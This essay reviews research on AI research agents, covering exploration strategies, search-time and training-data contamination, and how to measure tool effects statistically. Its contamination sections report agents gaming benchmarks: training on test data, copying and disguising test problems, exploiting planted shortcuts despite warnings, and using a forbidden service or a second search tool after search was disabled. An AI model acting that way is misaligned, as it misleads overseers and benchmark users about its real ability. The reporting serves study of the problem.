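N is the number of versions so far, and k(n) is the number built directly on n. rank(n) is the number of the N versions that score below the best score among n and all its descendants. Using ranks instead of raw scores lets the same weight of 0.75 work for contests with very different scoring scales.

Suppose an agent has written five versions (the scores are invented):

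| Version | Built on | Score | Versions built on it | Rank term | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.80 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| B | A | 0.86 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| C | A | 0.84 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| D | B | 0.82 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| E | B | 0.83 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Three versions score lower than C, so C's rank term is 3/4. Nothing builds on C yet, so its bonus is 0.75 · √(ln 6) ≈ 1.00. UCB1 therefore picks C. Greedy would pick B again, although two attempts to improve B have already failed. Chain would pick E because it is the latest version, and best-of-N would build on none of the five.

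### The first FML-bench

The first version of *FML-bench*, from October 2025, is the usual source for the claim that broad exploration beats narrow refinement. It has eight tasks, each starting from a research group's published code and a standard method that the agent must improve. The tasks are:

- coping with data from an unfamiliar source
- learning from a few examples
- learning useful features without labels
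- learning new classes without forgetting old ones
- estimating the effect of a treatment
- resisting poisoned training data
- hiding which examples a model trained on
- treating different groups of people equally

Besides the final score, the researchers recorded how varied each agent's code changes were, how many experiments ran without errors, and how much time and text the agent used. They also calculated an "academic contribution rate", the share of changes that altered the method itself (for example, by introducing a new loss function) rather than only settings or infrastructure.

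One study compared three agents. The AI Scientist drafts many ideas and tests them separately, AIDE builds a tree of solutions, and the researchers prompted Claude Code to refine a single line of work. The AI Scientist and AIDE each ran with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Code ran with Claude Opus 4.1.

| | The AI Scientist | AIDE | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of code changes | 20.7–25.0 | 18.5–20.3 | 12.0 |
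| Academic contribution rate | 78–83% | 65–84% | 25% |
| Share of the 100 planned steps completed | 100% | 38–79% | 7% |

The AI Scientist got the best result on six of the eight tasks (tying with Claude Code on one), and AIDE won the other two. Diversity correlated with better performance on six tasks, most strongly on learning without forgetting (0.96).

The bottom row of the table shows that the comparison is confounded. Claude Code completed about seven steps out of 100, often because the model ended the run itself. AIDE's cloud service sometimes failed, and AIDE could edit only one file, a serious handicap in codebases with many. The agent with the broadest strategy therefore also ran the most experiments, so the results don't show whether its strategy or the extra experiments helped it.

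The scoring had problems too. The researchers kept only each agent's best result from three rounds, chosen by test score, which favours agents whose results vary widely. On the privacy task, the score measured how well an attacker could tell which examples a model had trained on. A score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing, but the benchmark treated lower scores as better even below 0.5, so The AI Scientist won with 0.175. An attacker who reversed every answer would score 0.825 against that model, slightly better than the 0.811 against the original model. Judged by distance from 0.5, The AI Scientist still wins with its GPT-5 result of 0.491, but Claude Code's 0.489 is practically as good.

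### The same benchmark with better controls

In May 2026 the group published a much larger version of *FML-bench*, and the claim about breadth no longer held. The new version has 18 tasks and six agents. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each ran three rounds of 100 experiments on every task. The final score, measured on hidden test data, was the improvement over the starting method, divided for most tasks by the full range of the scale.

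| Agent | Strategy | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search that expands the best version first | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Keep-or-discard | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best version or repairs a broken one | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving populations | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Many separate ideas | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Tree search with a rule similar to UCB1 | 0.132 |

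Plain keep-or-discard practically tied for first place. The AI Scientist v1, the broad explorer that had won in 2025, tied for last.

To measure exploration, the researchers turned every version of the code into a list of numbers, so that similar programs lie close together. They grouped the versions into clusters and divided the number of clusters by the number of working experiments. The rank correlation between this measure of variety and the final improvement was 0.01. Agents that at some point got further from the starting program did slightly better (0.115), as did agents whose changes were concentrated in a few directions (−0.14 for the number of directions). They calculated the number of directions as

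effective dimension = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. If all the variation lies along one direction, the result is 1, and if it is split equally between two, the result is 2.

The researchers conclude that going far in a consistent direction matters more than visiting many places. I would not rely on this conclusion, including when designing agents, because each of the two correlations accounts for at most 2% of the variation in ranks. Neither would remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for testing many things at once, for the twelve metrics tested.

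On the nine tasks where changes often helped, Autoresearch averaged 0.349 and The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.318. On the other nine, where most changes failed, Autoresearch averaged 0.035 and The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.067. This fits the way keep-or-discard stalls on a plateau. But about 60% of the gap on the harder tasks comes from one task, recognising coloured digits, where results varied greatly between rounds. The researchers also divided the tasks into these groups after seeing the results.

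The researchers' hybrid loop, which explores more widely once keep-or-discard stalls, averaged 0.208, which put it 0.015 ahead of the next best agent. They tested it on the same tasks that had suggested the idea. The result is reasonable but far from conclusive evidence for widening the search when progress stalls. The researchers had removed literature search from every agent that had it, so the benchmark doesn't test whether papers would have helped.

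### Variety among an agent's first ideas

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied variety on a larger scale and also tried to change it. They collected 11,000 runs on MLE-bench's Kaggle contests, using six language models and two families of harness.

Their agents began each contest by drafting up to five ideas. The researchers noted which type of model each idea used, such as a decision tree or a convolutional network, and calculated the entropy of the types. This is the base-2 logarithm of the effective number that Ning and colleagues calculated for their agents' proposals. The entropy is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 if five types are equally common, but only 0.72 if four-fifths of the ideas use one type and the rest use another.

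Agents with higher entropy won more medals, which Kaggle awards for finishing high enough on a contest's leaderboard. This part of the study is correlational, and the agents fall into two clusters. Those running on o3 and OpenAI's two open models had more varied ideas and did better than those running on Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM. The better models averaged 3.5 types among their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the others. A more capable model may both draw on more methods and write better code, so variety could accompany success without causing it.

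The researchers ran an experiment with one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the contests, with ten runs per contest. The ordinary prompt asked for different ideas and for increasing complexity from the first draft to the fifth. The altered prompt dropped both requests and told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. This change narrowed the agent's exploration, raising the share of contests in which it tried at most two types from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 points with one harness and 8.4 with the other.

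About half of this fall came from two contests on rewriting text as it would be spoken. The agents with the altered prompt kept trying to use T5, a language model that they couldn't get to work within the time limit. Agents with the ordinary prompt sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Variety helped these agents by making them less dependent on a single implementation working, rather than by leading them to better methods.

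The experiment also shows only that less variety than usual worsens results, not that more would improve them. Some of the loss may have come from removing the prompt's request for increasing complexity rather than from reduced variety. When the researchers changed the temperature instead of the prompt, making the model's word choices more or less random, the medal rate didn't change.

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (November 2026) still cites this study for the claim that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its performance. The citation is accurate in that the study found a correlation. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* also tested the idea-writing stage of The AI Scientist with GPT-5.4 and found that its proposals were the least original of any system measured, so an agent built to pursue many ideas does not necessarily have unusual ones.

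Audran-Reiss and colleagues suggested separating the model that has ideas from the model that writes code, so that either could be changed without affecting the other. MLE-Ideator, the system in *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), has this structure. Its coding agent can ask a second agent for ideas, and mostly does so after it has a first working submission. The two agents together did significantly better than the coding agent alone and got past points where it had stalled. Training the second agent on the results of experiments raised performance by a further 11.5% (relative). These results suggest that better ideas at the right moment help, but not necessarily that more varied ideas do.

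### When the agent can test its own code

In 2025, most harnesses asked a model for a complete program and then ran it. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied harnesses of this kind by separating the search policy, which picks the version of the program to work on, from the operators, the available ways of changing it, such as drafting a new solution, fixing a bug or improving a working program. They found that the operators limited progress more than the policy did, since picking a better version helps little if the agent can't do much with it.

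Brilliantov and colleagues repeated the comparison of policies in October 2026 with agents that could inspect the data, run code and debug it. Every policy used GLM 5.2 and had 24 hours for each of the same 29 contests. They also ran Malena, their single uninterrupted session, in which no outside rule picks the starting point. The table gives the differences with 95% intervals. A percentile is the share of human entries that the agent beat.

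| Comparison | Difference in percentile | Difference in medal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 over best-of-N | 2.71 (−1.44 to 6.60) | 5.3 (−1.1 to 11.8) |
| UCB1 over chain | 2.20 (−1.71 to 5.92) | 1.1 (−5.7 to 8.0) |
| UCB1 over greedy | 0.73 (−2.85 to 4.35) | 0.0 (−5.7 to 5.7) |
| Malena over best-of-N | 5.09 (1.34 to 8.98) | 11.9 (5.6 to 18.6) |
| Malena over chain | 4.58 (0.97 to 8.35) | 7.7 (1.1 to 14.8) |
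| Malena over greedy | 3.11 (−0.39 to 6.71) | 6.6 (0.5 to 12.8) |
| Malena over UCB1 | 2.38 (−1.06 to 5.88) | 6.6 (0.4 to 12.9) |

None of the four policies was significantly better than another, and the largest gap was 2.71 points, between UCB1 and best-of-N. Malena had a significantly higher medal rate than all four, though its leads over greedy and UCB1 were barely significant. The intervals are wide enough that moderate differences between the policies remain possible. They also reflect only the variation between repeated runs on these 29 contests, so they provide little evidence of how the policies would compare on other tasks.

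The policies may have had little effect because they controlled so little. Whenever an agent started from an earlier version, its prompt told it to study that version's design and decide whether to refine it or switch to another approach. An agent under the greedy rule could therefore abandon the best version's design. There were also few choices to make, because each attempt could take up to six hours and a 24-hour run might contain as few as four attempts.

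### Finding a good solution and choosing it

Best-of-N explores most independently, and it led early in the runs before slowing down. It was also the worst at choosing what to submit. Its chosen submissions averaged 6.8 percentile points below its best attempts, compared with 1.9 for Malena. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that Malena chooses better because it tests every attempt in the same way on the same validation data. Independent attempts may each set aside different data, which makes their scores hard to compare.

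The same problem appeared when three Malena sessions ran side by side on one machine, on a smaller set of 14 contests. The best submission among the three sessions averaged 71.8 percentile points, against 69.3 for a single session. But the submission chosen using the sessions' own validation scores averaged 67.8, against 66.5, and the medal rate fell from 55.7% to 52.4%. All these differences are well within the noise. When the sessions could also send each other messages, the medal rate fell much further, to 33.3%.

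An agent with more varied candidates is more likely to have a very good one, and to have one that merely looks good on its validation data. Papers found through search would presumably add candidates of both kinds.

### What the free-running agent did

Brilliantov and colleagues examined how Malena explored without a policy by labelling the techniques in successive versions of its solutions, using runs with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. They did the same for two of the published harnesses, AiScientist (unrelated to The AI Scientist) and MLEvolve.

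Malena first built one complete pipeline, from loading the data to producing predictions. It spent the rest of the run tuning parts of that pipeline by changing code rather than settings. It reused its saved models and data-loading code.

Early on, the agent spread its techniques fairly evenly over data preparation, feature design, architecture and training. Later it concentrated on improving its score, especially by combining several models and adjusting their predictions. MLEvolve's mix of techniques, by contrast, became stable after about a tenth of the run.

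Malena kept introducing unusual techniques during refinement. The researchers called a technique rare if few runs by the other systems used it, and by this measure Malena and MLEvolve used the rarest techniques. With both language models, for example, Malena independently arrived at pseudo-labelling, which uses a model's own predictions on unlabelled data as extra training examples.

Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that a capable agent already balances exploration and refinement without a harness to enforce it. The traces are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't show that rare techniques caused Malena's good results. MLEvolve used comparably rare techniques and did worse than Malena. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of runs, while none of the published harnesses exceeded 47.1%. People also use the word "breadth" loosely. Malena followed one line of work, which the first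 *FML-bench* would have classed as narrow, but within it used techniques that few other agents tried.

### Why the studies disagree

Agents' improved ability to implement their ideas probably explains a good part of the disagreement. In Audran-Reiss and colleagues' experiment, variety helped largely because the agent couldn't get its first idea to work. An agent that can run its code, read the error and try again has less need for other ideas to fall back on. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expected variety to become more important as coding improved, because agents would then need it to explore the possible methods. The comparison of policies a year later shows no clear sign of this yet.

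A stronger model can't be the whole explanation. The 2026 version of *FML-bench* used GPT-5.4 and still found sizeable differences between agents, though those that explored more widely didn't generally perform better. The agents shared an editor that made each change with a single call to the model, which couldn't test the code as it wrote. Being able to run code may matter as much as the model does.

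Audran-Reiss and colleagues and Brilliantov and colleagues both used Kaggle contests from MLE-bench, so differences between tasks explain less than one might expect, although the contests in the later study were mostly harder. Kaggle contests also tend to have well-known approaches that reward refinement, so neither study provides much evidence about problems where most changes fail. *FML-bench* found some benefit from wider exploration on such problems.

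Both studies also gave agents 24 hours, but the agents divided the time differently. Audran-Reiss and colleagues' runs averaged about 110 versions each, while Brilliantov and colleagues' agents made a few long attempts and did much of their exploring within each one. A policy that applies only between attempts therefore affects far fewer decisions in the second study. Best-of-N's early lead suggests that run length matters too, and that fresh starts improve results sooner than refinement does.

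The results make the most sense together if agents already vary their approach to some extent. Telling an agent to repeat itself would then do harm, while pushing it to vary more than it already does would add little. But how much agents vary unprompted is still disputed. On Cai and colleagues' programming task, the agent mostly stayed within one approach per run. On a task like that, a session can keep trying new techniques within one approach and miss a much better approach that another session finds in its first hour.

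## When search finds the answers or the test data

An agent with web access can also raise its score without exploring at all, by finding a solution that someone else has published. In ordinary engineering this is often the best outcome, because it avoids rewriting a program that already exists. It is a problem when the score is meant to measure how well the agent does research, because the agent gets the same score whether it copied the solution or discovered it.

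Contamination occurs when published solutions, test answers or test data leak into what an agent reads or trains on. It can happen by accident, as when an agent searches for a method and the results include the answer. It can also happen through carelessness, as when an agent trains on a dataset without checking whether it contains the test questions. Or the agent may use material that it knows is off limits. The score is misleading in every case, but a clear rule can only help with carelessness and deliberate use, because an agent can follow the rule and still come across an answer by accident.

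### Answers among the search results

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents on public question sets. One was Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the exam, including the answers, from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. In one case, the agent worked out its own answer, then saw a different one in the dataset and submitted that instead.

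The leaked questions might simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole exam was

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points

Half a point matters only when two leading models are nearly tied. But Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaks. Scores also fell when the researchers limited the search to pages dated before the exam's release, so later pages had been helping, though some of them may not have contained answers.

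Research agents find answers online more often when the test is older. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six sets of medical questions, mainly with Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent. On MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied, the agent retrieved the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. On the newer MedXpertQA, it retrieved the answers to 23 of 2,450, or just under 1%.

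The rate also depends heavily on the agent. On MedQA, another older question set, Tongyi Deep Research retrieved the answer to 2.7% of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the 100 sampled questions.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This looks too high for leaked answers alone, because the agent retrieved the answer to only 3 of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The estimate matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its accuracy on those where no search result pointed to a benchmark or exam site (20.8%). But the questions without such results may have been harder. On MedQA, the agent did better on the questions without such results (92.8% against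 88.0%).

### Published proofs on the live web

Research tasks rarely have an answer key, but someone may have published a solution. The clearest comparison comes from running *PACE*, the system for mathematical proofs, with no web access, with a frozen collection of earlier literature, and on the live web. Its 51 test tasks come from 24 published papers in applied mathematics. In each task, the agent gets the statement of a result and has to prove it.

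| Access | Complete proofs | Share of tasks | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web | 18 of 51 | 35.3% | 70.3 |
| Frozen collection | 20 of 51 | 39.2% | 75.2 |
| Live web | 29 of 51 | 56.9% | 80.8 |

The frozen search returned only preprints released before each paper's cutoff, the earliest date on which that paper's answers were known to be public. On the live web, the agent could find the papers that contained the proofs.

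gain on the live web = 56.9 − 35.3 = 21.6 points

gain with the frozen collection = 39.2 − 35.3 = 3.9 points

Only 18% of the gain remains when the agent can't reach the published proofs, but the other 17.7 points may not all have come from copying, because the frozen collection left out much more than the answers. It returned titles, abstracts and publication details, but never the text of a paper. Someone proving a theorem often needs the exact wording of an earlier lemma and the conditions under which it holds, and abstracts seldom include either. The live web also has textbooks and journal articles that the frozen collection lacked. Some of the nine extra proofs may therefore have come from reading earlier work, which is a legitimate use of search.

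The scores with partial credit show a similar pattern. They rose by 4.9 points with the frozen collection and 10.5 with the live web, so the frozen collection produced 46% of the live web's gain. Abstracts seem to have helped with parts of proofs, while the live web did more to turn partial proofs into complete ones. Copying a proof would have this effect, but so would finding the precise statement of one missing lemma. A fourth condition, with the full text of earlier papers but not the answers, would show how much each contributed.

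The 3.9-point difference could also easily be chance, because it represents two extra proofs and each task had one scored attempt per condition.

### Training on the test data

An agent that trains models can contaminate its result without looking up any answers, because the data it downloads may contain the test questions. *PostTrainBench* makes this easy because it gives the agent a base model but no training data. Its rules prohibit training on the test data, swapping the model or changing the evaluation code. If the language model that judges the runs finds that the agent broke the rules on data or models, the run gets the base model's score.

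One of the seven tests, BFCL, measures whether a model can turn a request into a correctly written call to a program. Its dataset on Hugging Face has a part labelled "train" that contains the evaluation data, which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice. In its 12 ten-hour runs on BFCL, this kind of contamination occurred with three of the four base models. It looks like carelessness, since data labelled "train" is normally meant for training and the agents' notes showed that they knew the rule against contamination. An agent that compared a few downloaded examples with the evaluation would have caught the mistake.

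In the benchmark's best-known result, GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for the version that Google itself had trained to follow instructions. The judge presumably cleared this run, since flagged runs got the base model's score. But the researchers acknowledge that the judge can miss violations, which leaves some doubt about the result.

An audit of more agents found 23 cases of contamination across five of them, ranging from possibly innocent to plainly deliberate. Claude Opus 4.6 trained on a public collection of programming exercises and may not have realised that some were derived from HumanEval, the coding test it was preparing for. Kimi K2.5 read the marking criteria of a health test and wrote training data to fit them, which tailored the model to the test without copying any questions. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test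 and left a comment in its code saying that it was repeating them to overfit. In another case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and disguised them.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent broke a rule deliberately. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so. The researchers think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see. If so, the agent had forgotten the rule rather than defied it, and repeating the rules during the run might have prevented the violation.

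Opus 4.6 had the highest average score on the benchmark, 23.2%, and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. The researchers suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That may be true, but their results are weak support for it, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second with an average of 21.6% and had no flags.

### What happens without the rules

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, removed four rules from the *PostTrainBench* prompt, including the ban on training on test data. The agent then cheated in 4 of 5 runs, compared with 0 of 4 under the original prompt. If the rules had no effect, the chance that all four cheating runs would be among the five without rules is

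C(5, 4) / C(9, 4) = 5 / 126 ≈ 4%

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The true evidence is weaker than this, because the runs also differed in their time limits and base models. The scores do show how far contamination can distort a result. With the same small model and two hours to train it, the two honest runs scored 5.5% and 4.3% on HumanEval, and the two that cheated scored 86.0% and 99.4%.

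It is slightly unfair to say the agent "cheated", because it broke no explicit rule. The prompt asked for a high score and no longer prohibited training on the test. The scores are still useless as a measure of research, but the person who wrote the prompt shares the blame.

In their main experiment, Prasad and colleagues planted shortcuts in the data of three small prediction tasks. In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as a single user. An agent can predict a row by looking up other rows from the same source, which works on the public test but fails on a hidden test with new sources. Seven agents attempted the tasks under two prompts, one of which explicitly warned against such shortcuts. The judges classed 60.2% of the runs without the warning as cheating, and 54.0% of those with it. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 percentage points, but the warning made no significant difference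 for four of the seven agents.

The 60.2% is too high as a measure of misconduct. Without a warning, an agent could reasonably assume the model would be used on the same users, and a human engineer might have built the same thing. The 54.0% is harder to excuse because the agents had been told what to avoid.

It is less clear whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong. Six of the seven showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that the judges agreed were cheating, but this includes runs in which the agent described the shortcut as a successful strategy. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 77.9% of these runs and questioned whether the shortcut was valid in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% but still submitted the solution.

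The experiments suggest that rules help but aren't reliable. Removing them from *PostTrainBench* had a large effect, but that result comes from nine runs. The warning in the main experiment had a small effect across many more runs, and Opus 4.6 received its 12 flags with all the original rules in place.

The design of the task also seems to matter. Prasad and colleagues ran Karpathy's autoresearch with five agents and saw no clear cheating, even when they set unattainable targets and told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results. They credit its detailed instructions and its log of experiments. When they asked for a log in the version of the *PostTrainBench* prompt that lacked the four rules, cheating fell from 2 of 3 runs to none of 3. But the agents in the main experiment already had to keep a log, and asking them to judge the validity of each entry made almost no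 difference (56.3% cheated with the request and 55.6% without).

### Searching a stored copy of the web

The most thorough way to keep an agent from finding answers online is to limit its searches to a dated snapshot, a stored copy of the web that holds nothing published after a fixed date. If that date is before the benchmark's release, the agent can read about existing methods but can't find the solutions.

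A date filter on an ordinary search engine is a weaker substitute. Han and colleagues used a filter that relied on each page's recorded date, so pages without a recorded date could get through. A page can also keep its original date after its owner adds new material.

OWE-Bench, the set of engineering tasks on which search made almost no difference to scores, uses a snapshot. The harness attaches the cutoff to every request without showing it to the agent, and the fetch tool never falls back on the live version of a page. In the simplest of several tests that Cole and colleagues report, the snapshot service returned none of 1,100 items created after their cutoffs, so the true failure rate is very probably below 3/1,100, or about 0.3%.

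An audit of the search results found that 3 of 300 sessions searching for research papers returned material that was either newer than the cutoff or impossible to date, as did 1 of 300 sessions searching for code libraries. Because these counts include undatable material, the rate of real leaks may be lower than 1%. Even one leaked page can matter a great deal if it contains the solution to the task.

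The cleverest test used forecasting. A model had to predict the outcomes of 150 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, using only search results from before a cutoff. The outcomes were already known, so any leak of later news would make the model look better than it should. The Brier score measures the error of such forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

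Each forecast is scored by its squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. With the snapshot, the model did as well as the market's prices at the cutoff. With only a filter on publication dates, it beat the market by 0.052, a suspiciously large margin.

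This test can reveal leaks that nobody thought to look for, because it measures their effect instead of searching for particular pages. Its weakness is that leaks of news may not resemble leaks of technical solutions.

Some agents on OWE-Bench searched for solutions to the benchmark but found none, because the snapshot is older than the tasks. Cole and colleagues note that such searches have succeeded on other benchmarks.

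A snapshot preserves the text of old pages but not the order in which a search engine would have listed them at the time. In a test with matched pairs, Cole and colleagues found that their snapshot slightly favoured papers and software that only later became well known, and that live search has a bias of about the same size. An agent could therefore get a faint hint about which of several competing methods later succeeded, even if every page it read was old enough.

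A snapshot also cannot remove what a model learned in training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that Kimi K2.6 answered 62% of a Chinese version of BrowseComp, the web-browsing test, without any web access. That score may reflect both general knowledge and memorised answers. Unlike retrieved answers, memorised ones raise the score with and without search, which leaves less for search to add. In *PACE*, for instance, any published proof that the model had seen in training could have helped it in all three conditions.

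If a test has been public for years, the snapshot must be just as old, so the agent loses every useful method published since. The separate cutoffs in *PACE* reduce this loss, because an agent working on a recent paper's task can use literature published until shortly before that paper appeared. But someone has to establish when each answer first became public.

A snapshot only works if the agent has no other way to reach the web. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that after the built-in search was switched off, search was still reachable through a second tool, and agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 task runs.

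## How to measure what a tool does to a research agent

Two careful studies of web search can report different effects even when no answers have leaked to the agents. "The effect of search" can mean several things, and researchers have measured different ones:

| Study | What differed between runs | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues, default prompt | Whether the agent could search, though few did | Average hidden score |
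| Cole and colleagues, research prompt | Whether the agent could search, and nearly all did | Average hidden score |
| Jeong and colleagues | A search loop and the extra model calls it makes | Mainly the best run on each task |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | Access to papers, new permissions and new instructions | Which experiments the agent ran, and the accuracy it could see |

These results can all be right. Search could, for example, raise the best of four runs without raising the average.

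### Offering search and using it

The +0.003 difference in OWE-Bench's main comparison is the effect of offering search, not of using it, since agents searched in only 13% of the runs with access. Cole and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin on the same problem in human studies, where some people offered a treatment don't take it.

If an offer changes nothing for agents that ignore it, then

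effect of offering = uptake × effect of using

and dividing by uptake gives the effect on the runs that searched:

estimate: 0.003 / 0.13 ≈ 0.023

lower end of the interval: −0.011 / 0.13 ≈ −0.085

upper end: 0.018 / 0.13 ≈ 0.138

The main comparison precisely estimates the effect of offering search, but gives only a very rough estimate of the effect of using it. It can't rule out that search raised the scores of the agents that used it by more than 0.091, or lowered them by nearly that much. For scale, halving the time limit in a separate test lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.091.

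The division also depends on two assumptions. One is that offering search affects a run only if the agent uses it. This could fail if an agent put off a decision because it planned to look something up later, then never did. Even a tiny effect of this kind matters. If the offer alone lowered the outcome of each of the other 87% of runs by 0.002, the estimate for the runs that searched would rise from 0.023 to 0.036.

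The other assumption is that uptake is exactly 13%, although that figure was estimated from 1,040 runs. This assumption matters less, because an uptake of 11% or 15% would change the estimate only to 0.027 or 0.020.

It might seem simpler to compare the runs that searched with those that didn't. But the agent decides when to search, and it may do so mainly when it is stuck. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, show how misleading such a comparison can be. They had ten models forecast the outcomes of 150 prediction markets at five points in each market's life, with and without search but with the same prompt. They scored the forecasts against the market's own price:

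skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A positive score means the forecast beat the market. Search raised Claude Opus 4.5's overall score by 0.52. Among its forecasts with search, those that took one to three queries scored −0.811, those that took four to seven scored +0.109, and those that took 13 or more scored −0.115. Claude may have searched longest on the hardest questions, and needed few searches where the answer was obvious and the market price was almost unbeatable. These scores therefore don't show that four to seven queries is the right number.

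An average can also hide cases where a tool makes results worse. Search improved every model's overall score, but lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point. Lee and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals, so some of the six drops may be due to chance.

In Cole and colleagues' follow-up, 79 of 80 runs searched, so dividing by uptake barely changes the result. Its interval of ±0.035 is about a third as wide as the one calculated above for using search, although it had far fewer runs. At 13% uptake, measuring the effect of use as precisely as at full uptake takes about 1 / 0.13² ≈ 59 times as many runs.

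However, the follow-up measures the effect of search when the prompt tells the agent to use it, including in runs where the agent would not otherwise have searched. An agent that searches only when it needs something may gain more from each search. To measure that gain, a harness could randomly grant or refuse the agent's first request to search. The comparison would then include only runs in which the agent tried to search.

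### How small an effect a study can detect

A study's power is its chance of finding an effect that really exists. By convention researchers aim for 80%, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. (This is 1.96 for statistical significance plus 0.84 for the 80%.) A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the published interval for OWE-Bench gives

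standard error = (0.018 + 0.011) / 3.92 ≈ 0.0074

detectable effect = 2.8 × 0.0074 ≈ 0.02

All 2,080 runs together are therefore enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.02 from offering search. That corresponds to an effect of 0.02 / 0.13 ≈ 0.16 from using it, which is very large for this benchmark. The same calculation for the follow-up gives about 0.05.

Researchers can easily understimate the noise when planning a study. When Cole and colleagues tested whether it helped to instruct agents to validate changes, they expected the differences between paired scores to have a standard deviation of 0.08. It was actually 0.129, which raised the smallest effect they could detect with 192 pairs from about 0.016 to 0.026.

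*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much identical runs vary. The study ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each, with web search off, on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Each program was scored by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one, on a million flights the agents never saw. A typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

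The number of runs needed in each of two conditions is roughly

n = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference one hopes to detect. For σ = 0.0107 and δ = 0.005, n is 72. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculate that distinguishing the agents they tested would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. They cite a study by Bjarnason and colleagues, on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, in which detecting a gain of two percentage points took about 9 runs of the benchmark and a gain of one point took about 36.

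### The spread on MLE-bench

Published results on MLE-bench rarely use more than three runs. Brilliantov and colleagues warn that the margins between systems can be smaller than the spread between runs of the same system. They attribute the small number of runs to the computing time required. Three 24-hour runs of all 75 contests take 5,400 GPU hours.

Much of this spread comes from the way agents divide their data, according to one of the sources they cite, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). If each attempt sets aside its own random validation set, a mediocre solution can win because its set happened to be easy. Bugs can also inflate a validation score. In earlier experiments, choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. After fixing the data split in advance and keeping a separate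 part for the final choice, Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that noisy evaluation had caused the decline others had attributed to overfitting. They add that the same noise weakens the earlier finding by Toledo and colleagues that elaborate search policies do no better than greedy ones.

A simple calculation limits how large the spread in medal rates can be. If the contests are independent and an agent has a 50% chance of a medal in each, the standard deviation of its medal rate in one run is

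0.5 / √T

where T is the number of contests. This is 5.8 points for 75 contests and 9.1 points for 30. For the difference between two agents with three runs each, it is 4.7 and 7.5 points. The true spread is smaller, because agents nearly always win a medal in some contests and never in others. But it is still substantial. The 95% interval for Malena's lead in medal rate over UCB1 ran from 0.4 to 12.9 points, so that comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 9 points.

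Percentile rank is usually less noisy than medal rate, because moving up one place on the leaderboard can earn an agent a medal but hardly changes its percentile.

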